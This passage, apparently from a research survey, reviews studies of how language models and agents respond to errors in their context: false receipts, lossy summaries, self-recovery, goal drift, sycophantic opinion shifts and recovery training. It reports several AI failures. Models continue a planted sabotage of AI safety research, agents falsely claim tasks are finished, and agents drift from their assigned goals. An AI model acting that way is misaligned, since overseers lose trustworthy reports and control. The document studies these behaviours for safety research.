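Other results suggest that thinking helps. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models often reach the right answer after an experimenter has put an error into their reasoning. In the video experiment, the reasoning model o3 lost the least of all 18 models when clues came one at a time, and it still relied heavily on the evidence in the frames. But it lost a lot in the conversations of Laban and Hayashi, where it had to produce things like code and database queries from incomplete instructions. Thinking seems to protect a model more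 when it can easily rederive the answer from reliable material in the context than when the problem is hard and the old answer looks like a good place to start, though even then the best models may lose little.

### What injected errors cannot show

An injected error may not resemble one the model would make. Cheng and colleagues took their wrong solutions from a few strong open models. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports falls of 38–40% with wrong answers in the context. It used the model's own most common mistakes for some tasks but random wrong options for multiple-choice questions. Such differences could bias the results in either direction. A model that made a mistake once may accept it again, so a mistake from another source could be easier to reject. But a capable model would not produce a history in which every simple sum is wrong, and it may imitate such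 a history more than it would a few scattered errors. Deleting real replies avoids invented errors, but it removes correct work along with the mistakes.

Edited histories also show how a model responds to a given share of errors, which is different from how much its own errors lead to more errors in normal use. Suppose the chance of an error is 1% plus 0.2 times the share of past answers that are wrong. With a completely wrong history, the model errs 21% of the time. When the history contains its own unedited answers, its error rate settles at only 1.25%, the solution to $e = 0.01 + 0.2e$. If the factor were 0.9, the rate would settle at 10%. To predict the error rate in a real run, a researcher needs to know how strongly the model reacts to the small shares of errors it actually produces, and histories that are half or entirely wrong reveal little about that.

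The running-sum task also has no environment that could contradict a wrong total, whereas a coding agent that uses a wrong function name soon gets an error message. A real mistake can have effects that editing the text does not undo. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing that step from its history does not bring the file back. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that experiments without an environment cannot separate these effects from the effect of having the mistake in the history.

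## Drift and recovery in long agent transcripts

Many agents act on things that persist, such as files, databases and bookings. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong night, deleting the request and the confirmation from its history does not cancel the booking, and it removes the only evidence of it from the context.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the history and the world separately. They saved an agent's complete state mid-task, including its database, so they could edit the history or the world and restart from the same moment many times.

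### Rewriting a mistake as a success

In one experiment, the agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. It uses tools to find the right value for each empty slot and then commits that value. Pakhomov and colleagues saved 319 states, each two-thirds of the way through a task and after the agent had committed a wrong value. Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, then took over for up to 24 steps. They received one of four histories:

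- the original, with the mistake in it
- a rewritten version, in which the agent appears to have committed the correct value, although the grid still holds the wrong one
- the original plus a message from the user that names the mistake and gives the correct value
- the original plus a message of the same length that contains no useful information.

Recovery here means the share of the next few unfinished slots (usually three) that hold the right value at the end. These slots usually include the one with the mistake.

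| History | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1 |
| Rewritten as a success | 43.7 |
| Original plus uninformative note | 50.6 |
| Original plus truthful note | 65.8 |

The models did worse with the rewritten history than with the original, even though the rewritten one contains the correct value and no trace of the mistake. If they only copied values they could see, rewriting would have helped. They may instead use the history to track what remains to be done, and so never return to a slot that looks finished. That can explain only part of the 6.4-point loss, because 4.1 points came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for those.

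The slot named in the truthful note accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points gained. In a separate run, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that pointed out the error without giving the right value had no clear effect. Software that tidies an agent's history usually doesn't know the right value, so it couldn't write the helpful note. But it could easily cause the loss by describing a step as finished when the result is wrong.

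The two edits differ in more than truthfulness, so the experiment does not show that truth alone makes the difference. The truthful note is a message from the user, leaves the wrong value visible and implies that work remains, while the rewritten step is the agent's own action and implies that the work is done. To separate these factors, the researchers would need to test a false note and a truthful edit of the agent's action. The 24-step limit also affected the runs unequally, since 80% of those with the rewritten history reached it, against 60% with the truthful note. The limit can't be the main cause of the gap between the two edits, though, because the gap was already 26 points after six steps, when few runs had ended.

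### Receipts that disagree with the database

A receipt is the environment's reply to an action, such as "email sent". Pakhomov and colleagues ran a second experiment in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that an agent controls by writing Python code. They stopped GPT-5.5 at its first successful change to the apps' data in each of 65 tasks. They either kept the success receipt or replaced it with an error message, and separately set the database to its state before or after the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from all four combinations. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

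| Receipt | Change missing from database (%) | Change present in database (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28 | 49 |
| Failure | 45 | 38 |

A success receipt lowered task success by 17 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10 points when the change was present. The 27-point difference measures how much the receipt's effect depends on whether the change was present. This difference was clearly positive for six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues eventually tested. The evidence was weaker for GPT-5, and they could not detect a difference for GPT-4o-mini.

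An agent is usually right to trust its receipts. In the ordinary AppWorld runs, all 72 successful changes had reached the database. A receipt is also an observation, so it counts as evidence under the intervention rule, while the agent's own action does not. Someone who edits receipts makes a reliable source unreliable without telling the agent.

The models often discovered that a success receipt was false. After a success receipt, they sent the request again in 53% of runs when the change was missing, compared with 10% when it was present. False failure receipts led them to repeat steps that had already succeeded, which would make a user pay twice if the step were a payment. In tasks where the step added a new row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row a second time in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

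Part of the effect may come from the wording of the failure receipt, which stated that no data had changed. When the researchers crossed history and world in the same way on the grid task, the difference was only 3.9 points. The analysis program they had planned for AppWorld could not run, so the figures there come from a replacement, whose results matched those of a second, independently written program.

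The researchers created every mismatch in AppWorld, so that experiment does not show how common mismatches are. On the grid task, agents produced them on their own. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that the agent declared finished, the grid still held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed. The receipts accurately confirmed that the environment had stored exactly what the agent sent, but not that the value was right.

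### What summaries lose

Long-running agents rarely keep their whole history. In compaction, a model summarizes the history and the agent continues from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems do this routinely in long runs, well before the context is full. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that the agent then has only the summary to work from, and later summaries must be based on it too. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries in a row.

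Compaction also makes the intervention rule harder to apply. Formatting in a full history separates tool results from the model's own plans and guesses, but a summary turns both into ordinary sentences. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most contain requests for decisions and next steps. Afterwards, the agent cannot distinguish a plan that the summariser invented from a fact that the environment established. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes checking the summary against the history during compaction, while the history is still available.

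A summary can also repeat an agent's false claim that it has finished a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to make such claims.

Agents can also repeat work when they lose the record of having finished it. *T1* (2026), a project that trained agents to work in a computer terminal, describes a configuration mistake that made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary fail. The agents continued with a short fragment of their history and repeated completed work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. *CompactionRL* (2026) kept the working agent the same, changed only the model that wrote the summaries, and found that task success depends on the quality of the summary.

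*You don't need long context* (2026) finds that agents can complete long tasks without their full history in context. It gives the example of an agent that tosses coins and must later report one particular toss. A summary of fixed size cannot hold an unlimited number of tosses, so an agent with only the summary will eventually fail. An agent that can search a complete record stored outside the context does not have this problem.

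The findings of Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that a summary should keep a mistake for as long as its effects last, and state what those effects are. "The hotel booking is for the wrong night and still active" is more useful than "hotel booked" or no mention of the booking. Another option is to restore both the history and the database to a point before the error, so that they still match. This works for a file but not for an email that someone has already read. Pakhomov and colleagues tested single edits, not complete summarising systems, so it is still unknown how much harm real summaries cause. They recommend running such systems from saved states and scoring the final state of the world.

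### Recovery without outside help

Agents also find and fix errors on their own. Duan, Jia and colleagues studied this in *When to Intervene?* (2026), using 1,259 recorded runs of agents browsing websites, editing documents and spreadsheets, or working across several desktop programs. In one run, an agent trying to enter a departure airport on an airline's website typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

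Two language models separately marked the errors in each run. For each error, they recorded where it began, where the agent noticed it (if that was visible), and what observable state would show that the problem was gone. Three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers went through the whole run again and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels while checking, which may have influenced their judgments.

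The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps on desktop tasks and at most three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. The gap was about as large on tasks where both models made errors, so differences in task difficulty do not explain it.

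Duan and colleagues then asked whether recovering from one error helps with the next. They paired each error an agent had recovered from with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. The agents recovered from the later error in 56.8% of all pairs, in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were the same type, and in 47.5% of the other 413. The researchers conclude that agents benefit from their experience with errors of the same type.

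The figures do not establish this, because the pairs include no earlier errors from which the agent failed to recover, which would be needed for comparison. The same pattern can appear when agents learn nothing. Suppose half of all errors are of an easy type, with a 90% chance of recovery, and half are of a hard type, with a 20% chance. An error from which the agent recovered was probably easy, so the next error of the same type is probably easy too, and the agent has a 77% chance of recovering from it. If the next error is of the other type, the chance is 33%, which is below the overall average of 55%. The study also found a below-average recovery rate for different-type pairs.

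The way Duan and colleagues counted pairs adds to this problem. If an agent recovers from an error and then repeats it, they count the repeat as a new error. An agent that clicks on the wrong field ten times and corrects itself each time therefore contributes 45 successful same-type pairs, although it has not learned to avoid the mistake.

It is also unclear how much recovering from errors helps agents finish tasks. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Recovery probably causes some of this difference, since an agent that never corrects a wrong date cannot make the right booking. But easy tasks and capable models would produce more recoveries and more completed tasks even if recovery had no effect.

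Whether a run recovers fully also depends on how many errors it contains. If each error has a 52% chance of recovery, independently of the others, a run with one error has a 52% chance of full recovery and a run with four has a 7% chance. Runs with full recovery will therefore tend to have few errors, while those with partial recovery must have at least two. This could explain why runs with partial recovery succeeded no more often than runs with none. To measure the effect of recovery itself, researchers could save a run's state just after an error, correct the error in some copies but not in others, and compare the outcomes.

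Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, from at most the last five steps, whether an agent will recover without help. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors from which agents did not recover, depending on the model. They did not test whether intervening at those moments would have helped the agents complete the task.

### Drifting goals

An agent can also go wrong gradually, with no single error to recover from. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, sets a goal such as maximising profit. Emails and news then push the agent towards a conflicting goal, such as reducing emissions. Several models drifted, mainly because they continued patterns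 in their context.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at step $t$ as

$$GD_t = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{S_t - M_t}{B_t},$$

where $S_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and $B_t$ is the total budget. Zero means that the whole budget is in the right stocks, and one that it is all in the wrong ones. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at or very near zero.

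The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to recognise the right goal but often failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it fully. These takeovers all used the same drifting run, so another run might have given a different ranking.

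A model that takes over also inherits a portfolio, so its score depends on that portfolio as well as its own choices. In one version of the experiment, the goal had changed from reducing emissions to making a profit before the model took over. Most models then invested new money for profit but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its total budget. But keeping the stocks is a failure to fix an existing error, which is different from adopting the wrong goal. Unclear instructions can also contribute. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when the prompt explicitly included existing stocks in the budget. Testing a model with the drifted history and a clean portfolio, and then with a clean history and the drifted portfolio, would separate the effect of the history from that of the portfolio.

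A model's own history could also keep it pursuing an old goal. After a model had spent 15 steps seeking profit, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the thinking version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched. A general tendency to obey the system prompt does not explain these differences. When a user's message openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most prone to drift.

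Drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift levelled off in their experiments instead of growing throughout the conversation, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. In a hypothetical case where each turn adds 0.02 to the drift and the model corrects 10% of the existing drift, the total settles at 0.2. If reminders double the rate of correction, it settles at 0.1. A stable average is less reassuring for an agent that can do permanent damage in one step than it is for a chatbot's tone.

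A history can contain deliberate misconduct as well as drift. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Claude models acting as research agents inside AI companies. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. When given histories in which a sabotage attempt had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A separate model wrote these histories, so the results don't show how often a model's own misconduct would escalate. All four models could also tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may behave differently in practice.

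Newer models are not always more resistant to this kind of text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6. Prefill usually means text that someone else has placed at the start of the model's reply.

### Opinions that change with reading and conversation

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) put conservative philosophy texts in Grok-4's context without training the model on them. AIhub's article on the study, *The malleable mind* (2026), opens by saying that Grok-4 changed its political stance more than a quarter of the time after "being trained on" 80,000 words of these texts.

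Geng and colleagues asked a model a question, gave it a task and then asked the same question again. For political questions, the model read long texts, half conservative and half progressive, or did research on the web. For moral dilemmas and safety questions, it debated another model or faced its attempts at persuasion for ten rounds. Depending on the model, 7–27% of stated positions changed after reading, 2–11% after research, 24–55% after debate and 24–73% after persuasion. The models' behavior could shift differently from their stated positions. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices in tasks that implied a position.

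A model that samples its answers will change some of them when asked the same questions again, even if nothing happens in between. If it supports a policy with probability 0.9 each time, two independent answers differ 18% of the time. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after research, which suggests that chance changes are rare for these questions, so most of the 13.5% it changed after reading are probably not due to chance. The answers also tended to move towards the politics of the text, which chance would not produce. The figures for debate are harder to judge, because the researchers picked safety questions on which two models disagreed, and answers to such questions may be less stable.

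To test whether relevant information caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences closest in meaning to each question. On a selected set of conservative texts, Grok-4 changed its position in 90% of cases, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. When it read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed its position in 77% of cases. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information, but a few relevant sentences were nearly as effective as the full text for this model, and hiding 200 sentences of a book leaves most of its argument in place.

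A model can reasonably change its opinion if the context contained a good reason to. The belief martingale property rules out only changes that the reasoner could have predicted. For example, someone who knows that the next book is a one-sided case for lower taxes should not expect to favour lower taxes more after reading it. Geng and colleagues asked their first question before the model knew what it would read, so a shift towards the text's position could be coherent. A stricter test would tell the model which text it was going to read before asking the first question.

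Repetition gives a clearer test, since a repeated claim adds no information. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a fact and a user denies it, and that users deny such facts 60% of the time when they are false and 40% of the time when they are true. The first denial should lower the model's confidence to 86%, and it should stay there if the user repeats the denial four times. If the model counted all five denials as independent evidence, its confidence would fall to 54%.

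Models often move towards the user's opinion in conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' opinions over five turns with simulated users, most of whom held a definite view. The model drifted towards these users' side in 51.0% of conversations when they asked directly for its opinion, but in only 36.3% when they argued with it. The second figure is lower because the model had often conceded the user's points in the first turn and had less room to drift. These figures do not separate the effect of new arguments from that of persistence. Doing so would require comparing users who add a reason at each turn with users who only repeat themselves.

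Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the two kinds of change have a common source. They propose that a model defers to a user's false belief because it gives the user's statement more weight than the evidence behind it justifies. They found that the internal components that support this deference also matter for useful updating, so training against deference could make a model worse at accepting corrections. The truthful note that helped agents repair the grid was also a message from a user, and a model that discounted all user messages would have gained less from it. Tests of drift therefore need to include both users who are right and users who are wrong.

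## Training experiments: can models learn to recover?

During most of its training, a language model's input doesn't include its own mistakes. The model predicts each word of a document from the author's preceding words, even if its previous prediction was wrong. Authors make mistakes too, but a finished document usually contains only the corrected version. In use, the model continues from its own output, so it can end up continuing from kinds of text that were rare in its training.

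### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this problem in programs that imitate an expert, such as a driver in a racing game. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert encounters, and each step costs at most 1. Over $T$ steps,

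$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon ,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, so the probability that it makes one is at most $T\varepsilon$. That mistake can take it to situations the expert never met, where it may pay the full cost at each of up to $T$ remaining steps.

Errors can compound like this. Suppose a model copies a symbol, 0 or 1, a hundred times, with a 1% chance of miscopying each time. If it always copies from the original, one copy is wrong on average. If it copies from its latest copy, each error persists until another error reverses it, and about 29 of the 100 copies are wrong on average.

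The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and the expert then states the right action for each situation the learner reached. These corrections join all the earlier ones, the learner retrains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. This resembles the counterfactual training signals described earlier. With enough rounds, the method produces a learner for which

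$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations the learners reached, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $u = 2$, the extra cost is at most 2 plus the constant, compared with 100 under the first bound.

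The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. It also requires that the expert can recover quickly. A wrong file name has a small $u$ because an expert can correct it in a step or two. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, even an expert cannot recover it, so training in recovery cannot help, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

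Later theory qualifies the first bound. If the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run with probability $\delta$, the extra cost is at most $\delta T$. The square in the first bound appears because a fixed error rate per step lets $\delta$ grow with the length of the run. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), which treats next-token prediction as imitation with log loss, suggests that errors compound in practice because the distribution of whole sequences is hard to learn, not because of a basic limit of next-token prediction. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), log loss can avoid compounding entirely if the model is not misspecified. If the model is misspecified, efficient algorithms can reduce compounding only up to a point. These results concern how to make mistakes rarer and don't address how to recover from them.

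Researchers have long tried to expose text models to their own output. Scheduled sampling, a 2015 training method, sometimes fed a network its own previous word instead of the correct one. The network still had to predict the next word of the original text, even if its own word called for a different continuation. Kumar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to teach self-correction. As Nam and colleagues summarise it, the method rewards a model for improving on its first attempt and keeps that attempt close to what the model would have written before training. Without that constraint, the model could earn more reward by making its first attempt worse.

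### Wrong answers that nobody corrects

Nam and colleagues measured the problem across ten models and ten tasks before trying to remove it through training. In one set-up, the user suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the chat history contains one or more wrong replies from the assistant, and the user repeats the question without comment.

The falls of 38–40% mentioned earlier are relative and averaged over three commercial models, which differed widely. On 43 problems about shapes, two wrong replies in the history cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 45.6% to 16.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64.9% to 38.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the three, fell only from 84.6% to 79.3%, though a wrong suggestion from the user lowered it to 68.6%. In coding, five wrong replies reduced accuracy by 36% on average, and a wrong suggestion reduced it by 45%. For each model, Nam and colleagues chose 50 coding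 problems that it had failed on its first attempt, so these figures come from problems on which the model was already unreliable.

Accuracy fell further as more of the earlier replies gave wrong answers. The table shows the average accuracy of three small open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, by the number of wrong replies.

| Model | None (%) | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Five (%) |
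|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 15.7 |

The models mostly copied the repeated answer, even though each repetition should have counted against it. A user who keeps asking the same question is probably dissatisfied with the answer. After a wrong option was repeated ten times on graduate-level science questions, 75–99% of errors across seven small models matched that option. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given a share of one third.

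An earlier opinion attributed to the model could also influence it more than the user's opinion. On 56 controversial claims, the three commercial models gave the opposite of their usual answer less than 5% of the time by default. This rose to 18% when the user argued for the opposite view and to 28% when the history attributed that view to the assistant. Even harmless earlier replies made the output less varied. When the history contained five copies of one of its own replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave on average 8 different answers in 50 attempts at a user's question, down from 49. Nam and colleagues count this as a failure, but giving the same answer to a repeated question is often reasonable.

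### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues then trained the three models in the table with reinforcement learning, adding wrong answers to the context and rewarding correct final answers. They trained one version on school science questions and tested it on harder questions from other subjects, and trained another on questions about what people think and feel and tested it on other social questions. This training led to 43% higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions when the test context contained wrong assistant replies, and 60% higher accuracy when it contained a wrong suggestion from the user.

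These gains are relative too. Averaged over the three models and two subject areas, accuracy rose from 33% to 52% with wrong suggestions and from 41% to 56% with wrong assistant replies. The second increase is a relative gain of 38%, slightly below the reported one. Social questions and weaker models account for most of the improvement. With wrong assistant replies, Gemma-2-2B rose from 25% to 63% on the social tests, whereas Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three, stayed at about 58% on the science and knowledge tests.

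A poor baseline also inflates the 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-3B much worse at resisting users' wrong suggestions, cutting its accuracy on the school science questions from 72% to 14%. If ordinary training had left this model's average on the science and knowledge tests unchanged, the overall gain would have been about 46%. Some test sets also had only about 200 questions or scenarios.

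The models may have learned to avoid the answer in the context without checking it, which works if that answer is always wrong during training. This raises the accuracy of guessing among four options from 25% to 33%, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. A test in which every suggested answer is wrong cannot distinguish this shortcut from good judgment.

The training helped less with the models' own mistakes. Nam and colleagues let each model attempt the same question three times, with its earlier attempts in the context. On the graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 54% after three attempts, both before training and after training with planted errors. Gemma-2-2B did improve, scoring 35% after training with planted errors compared with 27% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the differences on a social benchmark were at most two points. Nam and colleagues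 explain that resisting a planted error only preserves an ability the model already has. A model's own errors are concentrated on problems it can't solve, so ignoring them is often not enough.

### Starting from the model's own failures

Three other methods train a model on its own mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use reinforcement learning. *Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to imitate successful recoveries.

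| Method | Where the model starts | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | After a wrong answer placed in the chat | A correct final answer |
| Failure-prefix conditioning | Partway through one of its rare wrong solutions | A correct final answer |
| Reflective Recovery | Halfway through one of its wrong solutions | Continuations that reached the correct answer |
| Self-ReSET | Where its reasoning first became unsafe | A safe answer that does not refuse harmless requests |

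Kim and colleagues wanted to get more training out of questions that a model already answers well. Their reinforcement learning method compares 16 attempts at a question and learns from differences in reward. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in 85% of cases, which leaves no differences to learn from. They therefore took 2,147 maths questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts, and collected one wrong solution to each. They cut each wrong solution at a point from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time, and trained the model to continue from the opening part (the prefix).

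Failure-prefix training, which uses questions accompanied by the beginnings of wrong solutions, raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same questions without the wrong beginnings gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty questions gave 44.0%. To measure recovery, Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 10% to 90% of one of its own wrong solutions. Every model's accuracy fell as this beginning got longer, but it fell more slowly after failure-prefix training. Given the first 30% of a wrong solution, the model trained this way lost 6.5 points, the original model lost 12.0 and the one trained on medium-difficulty questions lost 16.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more accurate overall but more dependent on a good start.

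Reflective Recovery needs no reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had a model attempt 3,000 maths problems eight times each, cut the wrong solutions in half and sampled five new continuations of each half. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} \log P(\tilde y_j \mid x,\, y_{<t},\, \tilde y_{<j}),$$

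where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ is the first half of the wrong solution and $\tilde y$ is the successful continuation. The sum runs only over the continuation, so the model learns what to write after a possible mistake without learning to write the mistake. Some of these examples may not contain a recovery at all, because a solution that fails in its second half can have a perfectly good first half.

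The fair baseline for Reflective Recovery is the same amount of fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, accuracy was 30.0% before fine-tuning, 34.7% after fine-tuning on correct solutions and 37.5% after Reflective Recovery. The 2.8-point advantage is equivalent to less than one of the benchmark's 30 problems, though accuracy was averaged over 32 attempts at each. Reflective Recovery also did better than the baseline on the other six benchmarks and with a 14-billion-parameter model, often by about a point.

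Chen and colleagues also conclude that their method keeps improving with more data, whereas accuracy on AIME 2025 after training on correct solutions fell from 35.3% to 30.0% as the training set grew from 8,000 to 10,000 examples. Their ablation weakens this conclusion, because accuracy also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%, when they used only first-round recoveries. It reached 43.3% only when they added recoveries from problems the model had failed on in the first round.

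Their evidence that the model learned to recover is indirect. The model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on AIME 2024, compared with 60 for the baseline, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. A model can learn to use these phrases more often without getting better at finding its errors, so a test like the one Kim and colleagues ran would be more convincing.

Self-ReSET applies the idea to safety. A separate guard model checks the reasoning of the model being trained and marks where that reasoning starts to become unsafe, such as with a plan to explain how to make a drug. The system stores the reasoning up to that point and later restarts the model from it. As training changes the model's failures, new examples replace the oldest ones, much as each round of DAgger adds situations reached by the current learner. Unlike DAgger, Self-ReSET has no expert to show the right next step, only a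 reward for the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 direct requests, half harmful and half harmless, and tested them on disguised harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on WildJailbreak, one benchmark of such requests.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Fixed unsafe beginnings | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
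| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

The third column of figures gives results for a method that also starts from unsafe reasoning, but takes it from a fixed set of examples. Starting from the model's own current failures worked much better for two of the models, but the advantage was under two points for the Llama model, so the source of the mistakes does not always matter much.

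### Recovery training for agents

Reinforcement learning can teach recovery only if the model sometimes recovers by chance. If a model takes the right corrective action 1% of the time, 16 attempts will usually contain no recoveries. One solution is to have a stronger model demonstrate them. *ReTerm* (2026) restores the files and history from an agent's failed attempts in a computer terminal and has a stronger model continue from there. After filtering, this gives about 10,000 recoveries for the agent to imitate. Restoring the files as well as the history ensures that the transcripts used for training match the actual state of the computer.

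*PivotOPD* (2026) also uses a teacher's guidance, for the turns just after a pivotal mistake. When the agent restarted from 72 such mistakes in simulated household tasks, it recovered about nine times as often as before training. A version trained only to avoid the mistakes recovered less often, so preventing errors and recovering from them are at least partly separate skills. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) uses fewer resources. It inserts a wrong tool call and its correction before a step from an expert's record, leaving the best next action unchanged. This teaches the agent to continue after an error has been fixed, but doesn't teach it to fix the error itself.

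Agents also get better at recovery without training designed for it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Both versions continued from the same 191 histories that contained a failed tool call. The trained version corrected the call at its next step in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the original. Such training exposes an agent to the consequences of its own errors. But failed calls are easy to notice because the software reports them.

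### Repairing damaged inputs without practice

Even a network trained only on clean sequences can cope with some errors. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers with zeros or other values and asked for the next number. The main model's accuracy declined gradually as more numbers were replaced, and was still 50% when about 40% of them were wrong.

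This shows that a model can tolerate errors without having seen them in training, although the quadratic bound might suggest otherwise. But these sequences are highly redundant. In 2, 4, 6, 99, 10, for example, the undamaged numbers are enough to work out the rule. When a model keeps a running total, its replies lack this redundancy because each depends on the one before. The damage was also random, so it did not consistently point to another answer as a repeated mistake does.

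After further training on sequences with half the numbers damaged, the model could tolerate damage to 90% of the numbers, up from 40%, and its accuracy on clean sequences stayed above 99%. Similar training also tended to help Llama-3-8B, a general language model, but the best amount of damage to train on depended on the task and the type of damage.

Garg and Beck also used the activations of a model's first layer to predict whether it would answer a damaged question wrongly. In five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, flagging the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk caught 16–33% of the failures, depending on the model. A system could use these predictions to ask for a cleaner input before the model writes anything, though it would still miss most failures.

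### What transfers to new situations

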